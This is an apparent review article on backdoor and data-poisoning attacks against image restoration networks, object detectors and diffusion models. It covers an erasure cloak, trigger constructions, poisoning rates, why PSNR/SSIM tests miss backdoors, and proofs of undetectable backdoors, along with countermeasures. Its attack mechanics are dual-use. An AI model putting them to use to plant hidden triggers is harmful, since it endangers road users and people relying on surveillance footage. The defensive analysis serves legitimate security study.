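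In the digital tests, the square measured 16 by 16 pixels and the signs were 50 to 200 pixels across. YOLO11X missed many of the altered signs, but the attack was less effective than the cloak. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the variety of stop signs the network has to recognise.

They then printed 20 pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and placed a printed square on each by hand. With the square in the centre, the sign disappeared completely in 17 of 20 trials and partly in the other three. With the square in a corner, it disappeared completely in 14 and partly in six. With the square next to the sign, a position not used in training, it disappeared completely in nine and partly in three. Zhu and colleagues also show successful examples with a real aluminium sign.

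The position matters because an output pixel can depend only on input pixels within a certain distance $R$, the radius of the network's receptive field. For a trigger of height $h_{\text{tr}}$, the altered area can be at most

$$h\le h_{\text{tr}}+2(R-1)$$

pixels high. If $R$ is 100, a 16-pixel square can affect an area 214 pixels high, enough for the largest signs in the digital tests. When a car drives closer and the sign grows to 400 pixels, a square that was 16 pixels on a 200-pixel sign grows to 32. The limit is then 230 pixels, and part of the sign should reappear. This is an illustration, not a result from the paper, and a transformer can have a much larger receptive field. In a test on one sign, Restormer still removed 60% to 80% of it with the square in a corner, while the U-Net removed less than 20%.

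### Losing the recording as well as the detection

A backdoor can also make a detector overlook people in an unaltered picture. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, built a backdoor triggered by a blue T-shirt costing about $3.50. They tested it on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, including scenes in a crowded cafeteria. When the attacker controlled the training, the three one-pass detectors, including YOLOv3, missed the wearer over 98% of the time on average in nearly all general scenarios.

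This physical testing is much more thorough than the two clips with the cloak. But in Ma and colleagues' attack, the detector fails to draw a box around the person, who remains visible in the video. A guard could still see the intruder, and after a theft the police could watch the recording or run a different detector on it. If the image signal processor has removed the person, the recording shows an empty room, and even a better detector couldn't find them. Running a second detector alongside the first wouldn't help either if both receive the same picture.

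Erasure should also carry over to other detectors more easily than the faint patterns that Jiang and colleagues used, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model responds. Zhu and colleagues tested only YOLO11X, so they haven't shown this.

Even someone inclined to doubt the recording may well trust it because it came straight from the camera. Image forensics has traditionally treated a camera's own output as trustworthy, but Masud and colleagues point out that this is no longer safe, even without an attacker. In one of their examples, a generative digital zoom changes two letters on a licence plate. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) had already warned that advances in computational imaging would soon make it difficult to authenticate pictures even shortly after capture.

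Some cameras sign their pictures cryptographically. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* calls the resulting record a "birth certificate" for the image. The signature can prove that nobody has changed the file since the camera signed it. But if the camera signs the picture after the restoration network has processed it, a picture from which the network erased a person will also have a valid signature.

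Masud and colleagues propose storing about 180 KB of extra data with each picture so that a viewer can recover the version from before a generative module enhanced it. They designed this to handle accidental errors by modules late in the processing. If a backdoored denoiser had removed a person earlier, the recovered version would not show them either.

The backdoored networks removed the person but left shadows and reflections behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for such inconsistencies as a countermeasure, but an investigator would first need a reason to check the image.

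### Access, distance and a moving camera

The attacker needs access to the network's supplier or to its training data. Zhu and colleagues tested attacks through the training data by poisoning 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of it without changing the loss. An attacker who can only poison data can't add the losses that make the fill believable, so the researchers trained a surrogate model with those losses and pasted its fill into the ground truth. This gives the victim's network one definite answer to copy instead of many possible ones. At 5% and 10%, it led to significantly fewer detections than poisoned pairs without the surrogate's fill. At 1% and 2%, the networks still recognised the cloak but filled the gap less well.

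These pairs would be easy to find by comparing the two pictures, since the noisy one contains a person and the clean one doesn't. A developer who generated new noisy pictures from the clean ones would also remove the trigger, as with the poisoned super-resolution datasets. An attacker at the supplier avoids both problems. The altered network has the same architecture and computing time as a clean one, so a customer couldn't detect the change by measuring speed or memory use.

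The cloak is also conspicuous to anyone nearby and in images from any camera without the backdoor, so it hides the wearer only from people who rely on the affected camera.

Physical triggers are generally sensitive to viewing conditions. Abbasi and colleagues name placement, viewpoint and image quality as the main difficulties, and Ma and colleagues found that distance and lighting mattered most for their T-shirt. Zhu and colleagues varied the indoor lighting with curtains and lamps and put objects in front of the cloaked person. They report that the removal remained largely effective, but they give only examples, not success rates. The removal failed when only part of a leg was visible, and when the cloak opened to show the camera its inside, which the network hadn't learned to recognise.

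The attack has not been tested with a moving camera. The background stood still in both test clips, which is realistic for a surveillance camera but not for a car. The networks fill each frame separately, and their training does not require the invented background to match from one frame to the next. A camera in a moving car may also see the real background just before or after the person blocks it, so the network could paint a wall where a doorway had just been visible.

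A person close to the camera should be harder to remove convincingly. If the person is 400 pixels wide, the middle of the gap is 200 pixels from the nearest real background. A network with a receptive field radius of 100 pixels would have only cloak as input there, so it would have to generate the fill without any information about the scene. The closest still photographs were taken at 5 metres, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how the removal rate changes with distance.

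## How do backdoors in generative image models work?

Zhu and colleagues' networks had to generate the background behind a person missing from the image. Generative image models are built to generate plausible content. They make a picture from random noise, often guided by a text prompt or another picture.

A restoration network trained by comparing its output directly with the correct image averages the possible answers, so a digit on a blurred licence plate that could be a 3 or an 8 becomes a smudge. A generative model learns what real pictures look like and outputs one possible answer, so it draws a sharp 3 or 8, which may be wrong. Because the results look better, developers now use diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many steps, for restoration tasks such as deblurring. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) lists inpainting and super-resolution among the applications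 of diffusion models. Users of these models have to accept some invented detail, which could make an attacker's false detail harder to recognise.

The first attacks on generative models targeted generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass and a second network is trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn planted backdoors in GANs. Salem and colleagues planted them in both GANs and autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it. According to Chen and colleagues, Salem's group assigned a chosen output to inputs containing the trigger, much as Jiang and colleagues later did with denoisers. This method doesn't work directly on a diffusion model, because its training never pairs a starting noise with a finished picture.

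### Noise that leans towards the trigger

To train a diffusion model, developers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. The network takes $x_t$ and the step number $t$ as input and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, a program called the sampler starts from fresh noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise.

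Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, add a second noising process for the poisoned examples. Their attack, BadDiffusion, starts from the backdoor target $Y_b$ and moves towards a picture $r$, an ordinary training image with the trigger pasted on:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,Y_b+\left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 in the target and −0.6 in the triggered picture. When $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ has fallen to 0.5, the pixel's noisy values centre on $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times(-0.6)=0.1$. By the last step they centre on −0.6, whereas an ordinary picture's values would centre on 0. The network can tell little from a single pixel, because the noise is larger than the shift. But the triggers in the main experiments measured 14 by 14 pixels, which gives the network 588 colour values to combine.

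For these examples, the network has to predict the noise plus a share of the triggered picture:

$$\epsilon+c_t\,r,\qquad c_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and measures how much of the picture remains after step $t$ alone. When the sampler starts from noise with the trigger added, it therefore subtracts some of $r$ along with the noise at every step, and the result moves towards $Y_b$. Noise without the trigger can lead to any picture the model has learned, but in training, noise shifted towards the trigger always led back to $Y_b$.

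### Early results on small pictures

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a model Google had released for CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures 32 pixels wide. They tried two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each with five target pictures, and averaged most results over three training runs. The table gives the range over the five targets. FID is the Fréchet inception distance of pictures generated without the trigger, and SSIM compares triggered outputs with the target. Before fine-tuning, the model's FID was 14.83.

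| Poisoning rate | Grey box, FID | Grey box, SSIM | Stop sign, FID | Stop sign, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.22–9.92 | 0.312–0.626 | 8.09–8.83 | 0.265–0.652 |
| 10% | 8.41–10.98 | 0.941–0.975 | 7.42–7.83 | 0.918–0.985 |
| 20% | 8.13–12.86 | 0.996–1.000 | 7.68–8.35 | 0.989–1.000 |
| 50% | 8.42–20.10 | 0.997–1.000 | 7.68–8.14 | 0.998–1.000 |
| 90% | 12.25–55.42 | 0.997–1.000 | 7.22–7.98 | 0.997–1.000 |

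These numbers don't support Chou and colleagues' view that 5% is sufficient in most settings. Ordinary pictures have an SSIM near 0 with the targets, so if each triggered output is either the target or an ordinary picture, the average SSIM roughly equals the share of successes. That share would be between about a quarter and two thirds at 5%, and above 90% at 10%. A rate of 5% did work when they trained a model from scratch for 400 passes over the data instead of fine-tuning it for 50, but that model's clean pictures were worse, with an FID of about 18.

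The extra training may explain the lower FID after poisoning, so the drop doesn't show that a backdoor improves a model. The natural comparison is a model fine-tuned on clean data for just as long. Chou and colleagues report an FID of about 28.59 for that model and call it better than the original's 14.83, which can't be right because a lower FID is better.

The experiment on CelebA-HQ, a set of face images 256 pixels wide, used a pair of glasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. The researchers judged a poisoning rate of 20% sufficient, and the FID fell from 8.43 to 7.43. The experiment had only one training run.

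Chen and colleagues developed their attack independently at about the same time, and each group calls its own attack the first on diffusion models. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the two as concurrent. TrojDiff makes the noise weaker as well as shifting it:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bigl(\gamma\epsilon+(1-\gamma)\delta\bigr)$$

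For poisoned examples, $x_0$ is a picture the attacker wants and $\delta$ is the trigger. With $\gamma=0.6$, generation starts from a mix of 60% noise and 40% trigger, which is a picture of Hello Kitty. In another version, the trigger is a white square in the corner, with a tenth of the usual noise inside it. When Chen and colleagues removed all the noise from the square, a grey patch remained in the generated pictures, probably because the model can't turn pixels that are always the same into varied content.

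The attacker can target a whole class of pictures as well as a single picture. On CIFAR-10, where the target was horses, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the triggered outputs as horses with the Hello Kitty trigger and 79.3% with the white square. The same classifier recognises 90.0% of real horses in the test set, so the higher figure is about as high as this measure can go. A clean model would also produce horses about 10% of the time, because they make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. On CelebA faces 64 pixels wide, the attack produced smiling faces with makeup and slightly open mouths 96.9% and 92.4% of the time with the same two triggers, respectively. When the target was a handwritten 8, which neither dataset contains, the attack succeeded at least 99.2% of the time.

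TrojDiff compares its backdoored models with a model fine-tuned on clean data, a baseline that BadDiffusion lacks. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored models had an FID between 4.59 and 4.81, compared with 4.60 for the clean model. These figures are for the same type of diffusion model that BadDiffusion attacks, and results with a faster type were similar. Each training step combines ordinary and triggered examples, so the attack has no poisoning rate comparable to those in the table.

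An attacker needs more access for TrojDiff than for BadDiffusion. TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the random part $\epsilon$ and uses a modified sampler to subtract the trigger, so the attacker has to control the program that generates the images as well as the network's weights.

### Faster samplers and text prompts

The original sampler is slow, so many users replace it with a faster one. BadDiffusion largely fails in that case. With a stop sign as both trigger and target, and 10% of the data poisoned, the mean squared error between output and target was 0.0095 with the original sampler. With DDIM, a faster sampler, it was 0.128, compared with 0.148 for a model without a backdoor.

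Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, trace BadDiffusion's failure with fast samplers to a factor of two. The original sampler subtracts the network's prediction and then adds a little noise. Most fast samplers add no noise and subtract only half as much for a step of the same size. Ordinary pictures are unaffected by this difference, but BadDiffusion sets the trigger's share of the prediction for the original sampler, so these fast samplers remove too little of the trigger. VillanDiffusion doubles that share when the attacker expects a sampler that adds no noise. The attacker therefore has to guess before training which kind of sampler the victim will use.

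With this correction, a poisoning rate of about 10% was enough on CIFAR-10 for all seven samplers that Chou and colleagues tested. On CelebA-HQ, a rate of 20% also produced a working backdoor, but the FID rose by between 25% and 85%. BadDiffusion had shown no such loss of quality on the same dataset, so it is unclear how well these backdoors preserve clean quality on larger images. Chou and colleagues think longer training would reduce the loss.

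VillanDiffusion can also use words as a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with the sum of two ordinary losses:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c')\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $x_t$ is a noisy training picture with caption $c$, and $y_t$ is the backdoor target with noise added in the usual way. The caption $c'$ is $c$ with a trigger word appended. This attack does not shift the noise, because the caption already specifies which picture to generate.

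The text encoder, which turns the caption into numbers, stayed fixed, so the trigger word had to change those numbers noticeably. The made-up word "mignneko" did so on both datasets and worked well. The word "anonymous" worked with descriptions of faces but badly with descriptions of Pokémon, whose encoding it hardly changed. When a trigger changes the encoding too little, the model tends to output the target equally often for captions with and without it.

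Most attacks on image diffusion models require control of the training and its loss function, as Ye, Chen and Dai (2025) note in *BadGraph*. However, the benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) describes an attack on text-to-image models that only mislabels part of the training set and does not change the diffusion process. Chou and colleagues' claim that ordinary data poisoning does not work on diffusion models therefore seems too broad.

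Later attacks on text-to-image models often alter less of the picture. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that output one fixed picture from those that replace an object, insert a patch or change the style. In one example, the trigger turns a dog into a cat and the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. They find these attacks harder to detect than fixed-picture attacks because the triggered pictures vary as much as normal ones. Unlike the attack by Jiang and colleagues, which outputs a fixed picture of a bug, these attacks show that a model can alter one detail and leave the rest alone, at least when it generates the whole scene.

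### Harmful content spread over a video

A text prompt leaves even more details unspecified for a video than for an image, because it rarely describes how the background should change over time. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hide the attacker's message in these unspecified details. They describe their backdoor attack as the first on text-to-video models. They assume that a customer pays an outside company to fine-tune a downloaded model and then checks only the quality of its videos.

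The tests covered three kinds of hidden content. In the first, the two halves of an offensive word appear in different frames. In the second, a background object gradually turns into something else, as when the text on a billboard becomes an insult. In the third, the style of the scene changes, for example from a peaceful place to ruins. Moderation programs that check one frame at a time can miss all three.

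To create a poisoned example, the attacker uses a language model to rewrite the caption as two descriptions, one of the video's start and one of its end. An image model generates the first frame and edits it into the last, and a video model fills in the frames between them. The attacker then adds a trigger to the original caption, pairs it with the new video, and fine-tunes the victim's model on a mixture of normal and poisoned pairs.

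Wang and colleagues tested two models, LaVie and Open-Sora. "Judged by model" is the share of triggered videos in which a multimodal language model found the hidden content, and "judged by people" is the share in which volunteers found it, from a sample of 100. FVD, the video version of FID, was measured without the trigger.

| Model | Hidden content | Judged by model (%) | Judged by people (%) | FVD |
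|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 327.39 |
| LaVie | Split word | 84.3 | 92.3 | 352.90 |
| LaVie | Changing object | 86.5 | 91.6 | 342.04 |
| LaVie | Changing style | 88.2 | 90.2 | 320.36 |
| Open-Sora | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 310.77 |
| Open-Sora | Split word | 80.5 | 79.5 | 355.04 |
| Open-Sora | Changing object | 81.6 | 83.3 | 358.12 |
| Open-Sora | Changing style | 96.4 | 93.5 | 312.31 |

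The backdoor usually works, but it is easier to notice on Open-Sora. Two of the three versions raise the FVD by about 15% compared with clean fine-tuning. The triggered videos also preserve less of the requested content, with scores dropping from 89.6% to between 71% and 75%. On LaVie, this score falls by at most 6 points.

The volunteers were looking for the hidden content, so their high detection rates show that viewers can perceive it, but don't show that a casual viewer would overlook the attack. Wang and colleagues also studied text-to-video models, which perform a different task from the video world models that predict road scenes for a driving planner.

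### How much of this applies to restoration?

Most of the evidence concerns models that generate pictures from noise or text, and it does not apply directly to restoration. In BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, the trigger is in the starting noise. A restoration program normally generates that noise itself, so an attacker can't change it by putting a sticker in front of the camera or even by altering the camera's picture.

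Chou and colleagues ran a small restoration test with BadDiffusion. They damaged 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures by adding noise, or by removing lines or a box, and had a backdoored model repair them. The model repaired pictures that lacked the trigger, a stop sign, and output the attacker's target picture when the trigger was present. The test used one trigger, one target and pictures 32 pixels wide. VillanDiffusion repeats the test with several samplers and also reports success.

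Many diffusion models for restoration receive the degraded picture as an input at every step, just as a text-to-image model receives its caption. An attacker could use VillanDiffusion's two losses for captions, with a degraded picture as $c$ and the same picture with the trigger as $c'$. The trigger would be in the camera's picture, and the starting noise could stay random. Ordinary training on a poisoned dataset minimises a similar sum of losses, so someone who only supplies data, as in *BadSR*, might succeed too. This follows from the form of the loss, but it needs to be tested experimentally.

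A limited search found no attack from 2025 or 2026 on a diffusion-based denoiser or super-resolution model, though one may exist. *MixBridge* is the closest match, because its bridge models start from the degraded image instead of pure noise.

A degraded input restricts an attacker more than a prompt does, because a restored street still has to match the blurred one, but it doesn't fully determine fine detail. In fourfold super-resolution, each input pixel becomes 16 output pixels, and many different sets of 16 shrink back to the same input pixel. An attacker could choose a target that differs from the correct output only in such details, such as one digit on a distant licence plate. Shrinking the ground truths and comparing them with the inputs should expose the altered ground truths in *BadSR*, but with such a target there would be little to detect apart from the trigger.

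## Why do standard quality checks pass a backdoored network?

A developer who receives a restoration network usually runs it on test pictures and compares its average PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS with published figures. Many of the backdoored networks described so far would pass, for three reasons. The test pictures contain no trigger. The scores average over so many pixels and pictures that a small false area hardly changes them. Finally, the scores measure how closely a picture resembles a reference or how natural it looks, and a picture can do well on both while showing the scene wrongly.

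### Three thousand pictures without a trigger

Suppose a network restores 3,000 test pictures without a fault. If its true failure rate on such pictures is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails on at most about 0.1% of similar pictures. This assumes the pictures were chosen independently, and neighbouring frames from a few videos would support a much weaker claim. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean one bad frame every 33 seconds on average for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

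The bound gives no information about triggered pictures. If a share $q$ of all pictures contains the trigger, the overall failure rate is

$$q\,s+(1-q)\,f,$$

where $s$ is the failure rate on triggered pictures and $f$ the rate on clean ones. In the test set $q$ is zero, so the network could fail on every triggered picture without affecting the result. Testing three million pictures would tighten the bound on $f$ and still leave $s$ unknown. Once the network is in use, the attacker decides which pictures contain the trigger.

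In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on typical customers, but random spot checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs, which the company can choose.

A test set could contain a trigger by accident if the trigger is an everyday object. For example, someone in the test images might be wearing the blue T-shirt from Ma and colleagues' attack on detectors. But a faint pattern with a specific value at every pixel will almost never appear by chance.

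### A missing pedestrian in a 30 dB picture

Even if a triggered picture got into the test set, the average scores might not reveal it. PSNR averages the squared error over the whole picture, so it doesn't show where the errors are.

Take a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels in which a backdoored network has erased a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If the invented background differs from the real pedestrian by 50 grey levels at each pixel, the erasure adds about

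$$\frac{40\times100\times50^2}{1920\times1080}\approx4.8$$

to the mean squared error. A restoration with a PSNR of 30 dB already has an error of about 65, so the total rises to about 70 and the PSNR falls to 29.7 dB. The same drop would occur if the typical error per pixel rose from 8.1 to 8.4 levels across the whole frame, which nobody would notice. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night might differ from the background by only 20 levels, and erasing them would lower the PSNR by 0.05 dB.

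A pedestrian missing from one of 1,000 test pictures changes the average PSNR by about 0.0003 dB. If scores vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the standard error of that average is about 0.09 dB, roughly 300 times as large as the change.

SSIM has the same weakness. With the common 11-by-11-pixel window, about 5,500 of the frame's two million windows overlap the pedestrian. Even if the score dropped from 1 to 0 in all of them, the frame's average would fall by less than 0.003.

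Medical imaging has a similar problem even without an attacker. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how an enhanced scan can have low error and look good but fail to show a small lesion, which makes the enhancement a failure if the scan was meant to find lesions.

Averaging can also hide failures when the developer measures detection directly. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) warns that averaging the overlap between detected boxes and real objects heavily masks objects the detector missed altogether.

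### False content that looks right

An error spread over the whole picture and an error that changes its meaning can produce the same quality score. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows a super-resolved picture in which a building has become a rock formation, yet this picture has a higher PSNR than a more faithful version.

They tested how well the usual scores detect such false content. Six generative super-resolution methods each enlarged 90 photographs fourfold. Then 200 people compared the results with the originals and rated false or missing content from 1 to 5, ignoring differences only in sharpness or noise. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

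| Score | Needs the ground truth? | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Yes | 0.162 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.083 |
| MUSIQ | No | −0.008 |
| CLIP-IQA | No | 0.168 |
| VHA | Yes | 0.618 |

These errors came from ordinary networks, so the result applies to backdoors only by analogy. All six methods also do the same job reasonably well, and the correlations might be higher over a wider range of quality. But an effective backdoor would also produce false images within this narrow range.

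VHA, the researchers' own score, uses a vision-language model to write questions and short answers about the ground truth, covering objects, text, colour and texture. It then measures how much each answer's probability falls when the model receives the restored picture instead. This can reveal lost content, such as an erased pedestrian. A second set of questions, written about the restored picture and tested against the ground truth, can reveal additions, such as a false stop sign. Scores based on both sets agreed better with human judgement than scores based on either alone.

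All of this requires a ground truth, the clean image, which a system in use doesn't have. The remaining scores, such as MUSIQ, are calculated from the output alone. If a network erases a pedestrian so well that the output is identical to its output for the same street when empty, both outputs must get the same score, although only one is accurate. The score may fall if the network replaces the pedestrian with a blur, so these scores are less likely to reveal an attack when the network invents convincing detail, as Zhu and colleagues' networks did.

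*Hallucination Score* (2025) found that quality scores computed without ground truth can be higher for pictures with more false content. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, compared restored pictures with the originals and rated their faithfulness from 1 (severe false content) to 5 (little or none). Its ratings were about as close to the human average as an individual person's were. On about 3,000 pictures restored by each of four networks, pictures with higher scores on MUSIQ, which doesn't use ground truth, tended to have lower faithfulness ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.23. Bicubic enlargement, which smooths between existing pixels and adds no detail, had a MUSIQ score of only 19.9 but a faithfulness rating of 4.67, while a diffusion-based network called PASD had 65.5 and 2.54.

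In one experiment, the researchers trained another diffusion-based network, SeeSR, to lower its pixel error and raise its MUSIQ score. At one setting, PSNR rose from 23.68 to 25.63 dB and MUSIQ from 68.67 to 75.0, while the faithfulness rating fell from 2.99 to 1.61. Nobody was trying to insert false content, and a developer who checked only PSNR and MUSIQ would have seen both improve. LPIPS worsened from 0.319 to 0.435, so checking it as well would have helped here.

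### Quality scores against detection accuracy

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) tested whether better quality scores for restored pictures mean better object detection. They rendered simulated driving scenes clear and with three densities of fog, then passed the foggy pictures through different dehazers and on to a YOLOv8 detector trained on clear pictures. The test used 7,188 frames per fog density. On clear frames, the detector's mAP was 0.692 out of 1.

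| Input to the detector | Light fog, PSNR (dB) | Light fog, mAP | Moderate fog, PSNR (dB) | Moderate fog, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy picture | 14.00 | 0.561 | 12.92 | 0.459 |
| Dark channel prior | 12.95 | 0.627 | 12.87 | 0.557 |
| DehazeFormer-S | 14.84 | 0.585 | 14.25 | 0.501 |
| DehazeFormer-S, trained further on these scenes | 26.43 | 0.609 | 25.46 | 0.559 |

In light fog, the dark channel prior, a 2009 formula that needs no training, helps the detector most, even though its output is further from the clear picture than the foggy input was. The retrained DehazeFormer's PSNR is over 13 dB higher, but its mAP is slightly lower. Panwar and colleagues explain that the older method strongly boosts contrast, which makes outlines easier to detect, while PSNR and SSIM reward accurate colour and texture. Retraining did improve DehazeFormer's mAP, so PSNR can still help compare versions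 of one network. The study covers only three dehazers and one detector, and its simulated scenes have no labelled pedestrians.

*RainDancer* (2026) also reports that a higher PSNR after removing rain from video does not always lead to better detection or segmentation. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) suggests that this can happen because halos and distorted edges fall on the few pixels that show a distant drone.

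In the largest comparison, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, made 2.5 million degraded versions of 10,000 photographs and ran 75 vision models on them without restoring the images first. For object detection, the rank correlation between image quality and the models' performance was 0.32 for PSNR, 0.44 for SSIM and 0.53 for LPIPS. For classification, it was between 0.24 and 0.32. Performance fell quickly as damage to the main objects increased but only gradually as damage to the background increased, a difference that an average over all pixels can't reflect.

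A good quality score is weak evidence of good detection even when all the errors are accidental. An attacker can choose the errors that harm the detector most for a given loss of PSNR, as Jiang and colleagues did with their faint pattern.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that finding a backdoor in some classifiers can be impossible, even for a buyer who tests at length or inspects the weights. Their two constructions rest on different assumptions and hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

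The more general construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part, which might be the least significant digits of a loan amount.

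Valid signatures are so rare that, without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this unproven assumption. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who examines the classifier's code or weights.

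The other construction survives such an examination, but it covers only simple networks. The main example classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr),$$

where the vectors $g_i$ and shifts $b_i$ are random numbers and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker trains honestly on the buyer's own data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and so flips the answer. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honest one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type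 of artificial neuron, based on a different hardness assumption.

This second result does not cover restoration networks, which have many layers, all of them trained, and output images. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training that adjusts the random layer.

The signature argument, by contrast, should carry over to restoration networks. The theorem concerns classifiers, but the argument depends on how hard the triggering inputs are to find, not on what the network outputs. An attacker could hide a signature in the lowest bits of a picture and have the network output a false scene whenever the signature is valid. No test that only runs the network on pictures could then be guaranteed to expose the backdoor, whatever quality score it used. The attacker would need access to the digital image, since a camera's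 noise would destroy an exact signature. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance.

The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. If training on labelled examples teaches a network to recognise the trigger, the defender can repeat the training to obtain a detector. In tests on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together or both stayed at chance.

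The limit doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, and a developer with a clean test set has none.

### What a better check would measure

A developer can measure whether objects are preserved in the restored image, instead of comparing pixel values. *PhysDNet* (2026), for example, adds heavy artificial fog to real driving frames and reports how much of the lost detection accuracy a dehazer recovers. Its larger network recovers 54.9% of the loss, compared with 43.1% for the best competing method. For safety, the developer should also list each object that the detector finds in the ground-truth image but not in the restored one, because an average can hide one missing pedestrian.

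When the system is in use, the degraded input can replace the ground truth as the reference. A detector would run on the picture before and after restoration, and an object that disappears would raise an alarm. New objects are less suspicious, since restoration is meant to reveal them. This comparison works only if the detector can find objects in the degraded picture. In dense fog, Panwar and colleagues' standard detector found only 25% of the labelled vehicles, so it would have missed most erasures. A detector trained on foggy pictures found 59%, close to the 62% that the standard detector found in clear weather. It would be a much better choice for this check.

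Reporting the score of the worst region would expose the missing pedestrian in the earlier example. The PSNR was 29.7 dB over the whole frame but only 14.2 dB in the 40 by 100 pixels where the pedestrian had been. *The object detection method aids in image reconstruction evaluation and clinical interpretation* (2024) supports measuring by region, because it found that in knee scans SSIM correlated only moderately with detection accuracy when computed over the whole image, but strongly when computed only over the boxes around relevant structures. Ordinary restorations also have bad regions, such as foliage, so the developer would need a trusted network for comparison.

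Checking the worst region would not reveal a faint pattern that misleads the detector. A pattern that changes every pixel by 10 levels would not by itself lower any region's PSNR much below 28 dB. Comparing the detected objects could reveal such a pattern, so the two checks complement each other.

Neither check would reveal a backdoor before deployment if the test pictures contain no trigger. The developer has to look for inputs that make the network misbehave, for example by searching for a faint pattern $t$ that changes the output as much as possible:

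$$\max_{|t|\le\epsilon}\;\lVert F(x+t)-F(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change at each pixel, and the search uses many pictures $x$ at once. Clean networks also react to some patterns, so the developer should run the same search on a trusted network for comparison. The search covers only faint patterns added to the whole picture. Finding a coloured square or a patterned cloak would require searching over small patches or textures. No efficient search would find a signature.

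## What happens to a vehicle that relies on the altered image?

A backdoored restoration network endangers traffic only if a vehicle uses one, and there is little evidence that production cars do. Suppliers do market neural image signal processors for driving. Jagdale's *AI Processors Feature Augmented Image Signal Processing for Self Driving Vehicles* (2022) describes one from the chip maker Ambarella that uses neural networks for several image processing tasks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Chips&Media and Visionary.ai Introduce First Fully AI-Driven Image Signal Processor* reports that the processor from Visionary.ai improves object detection in low light by over 75% and cuts false positives by 91%. These figures presumably come from the companies, and a product launch doesn't show that any car uses the product.

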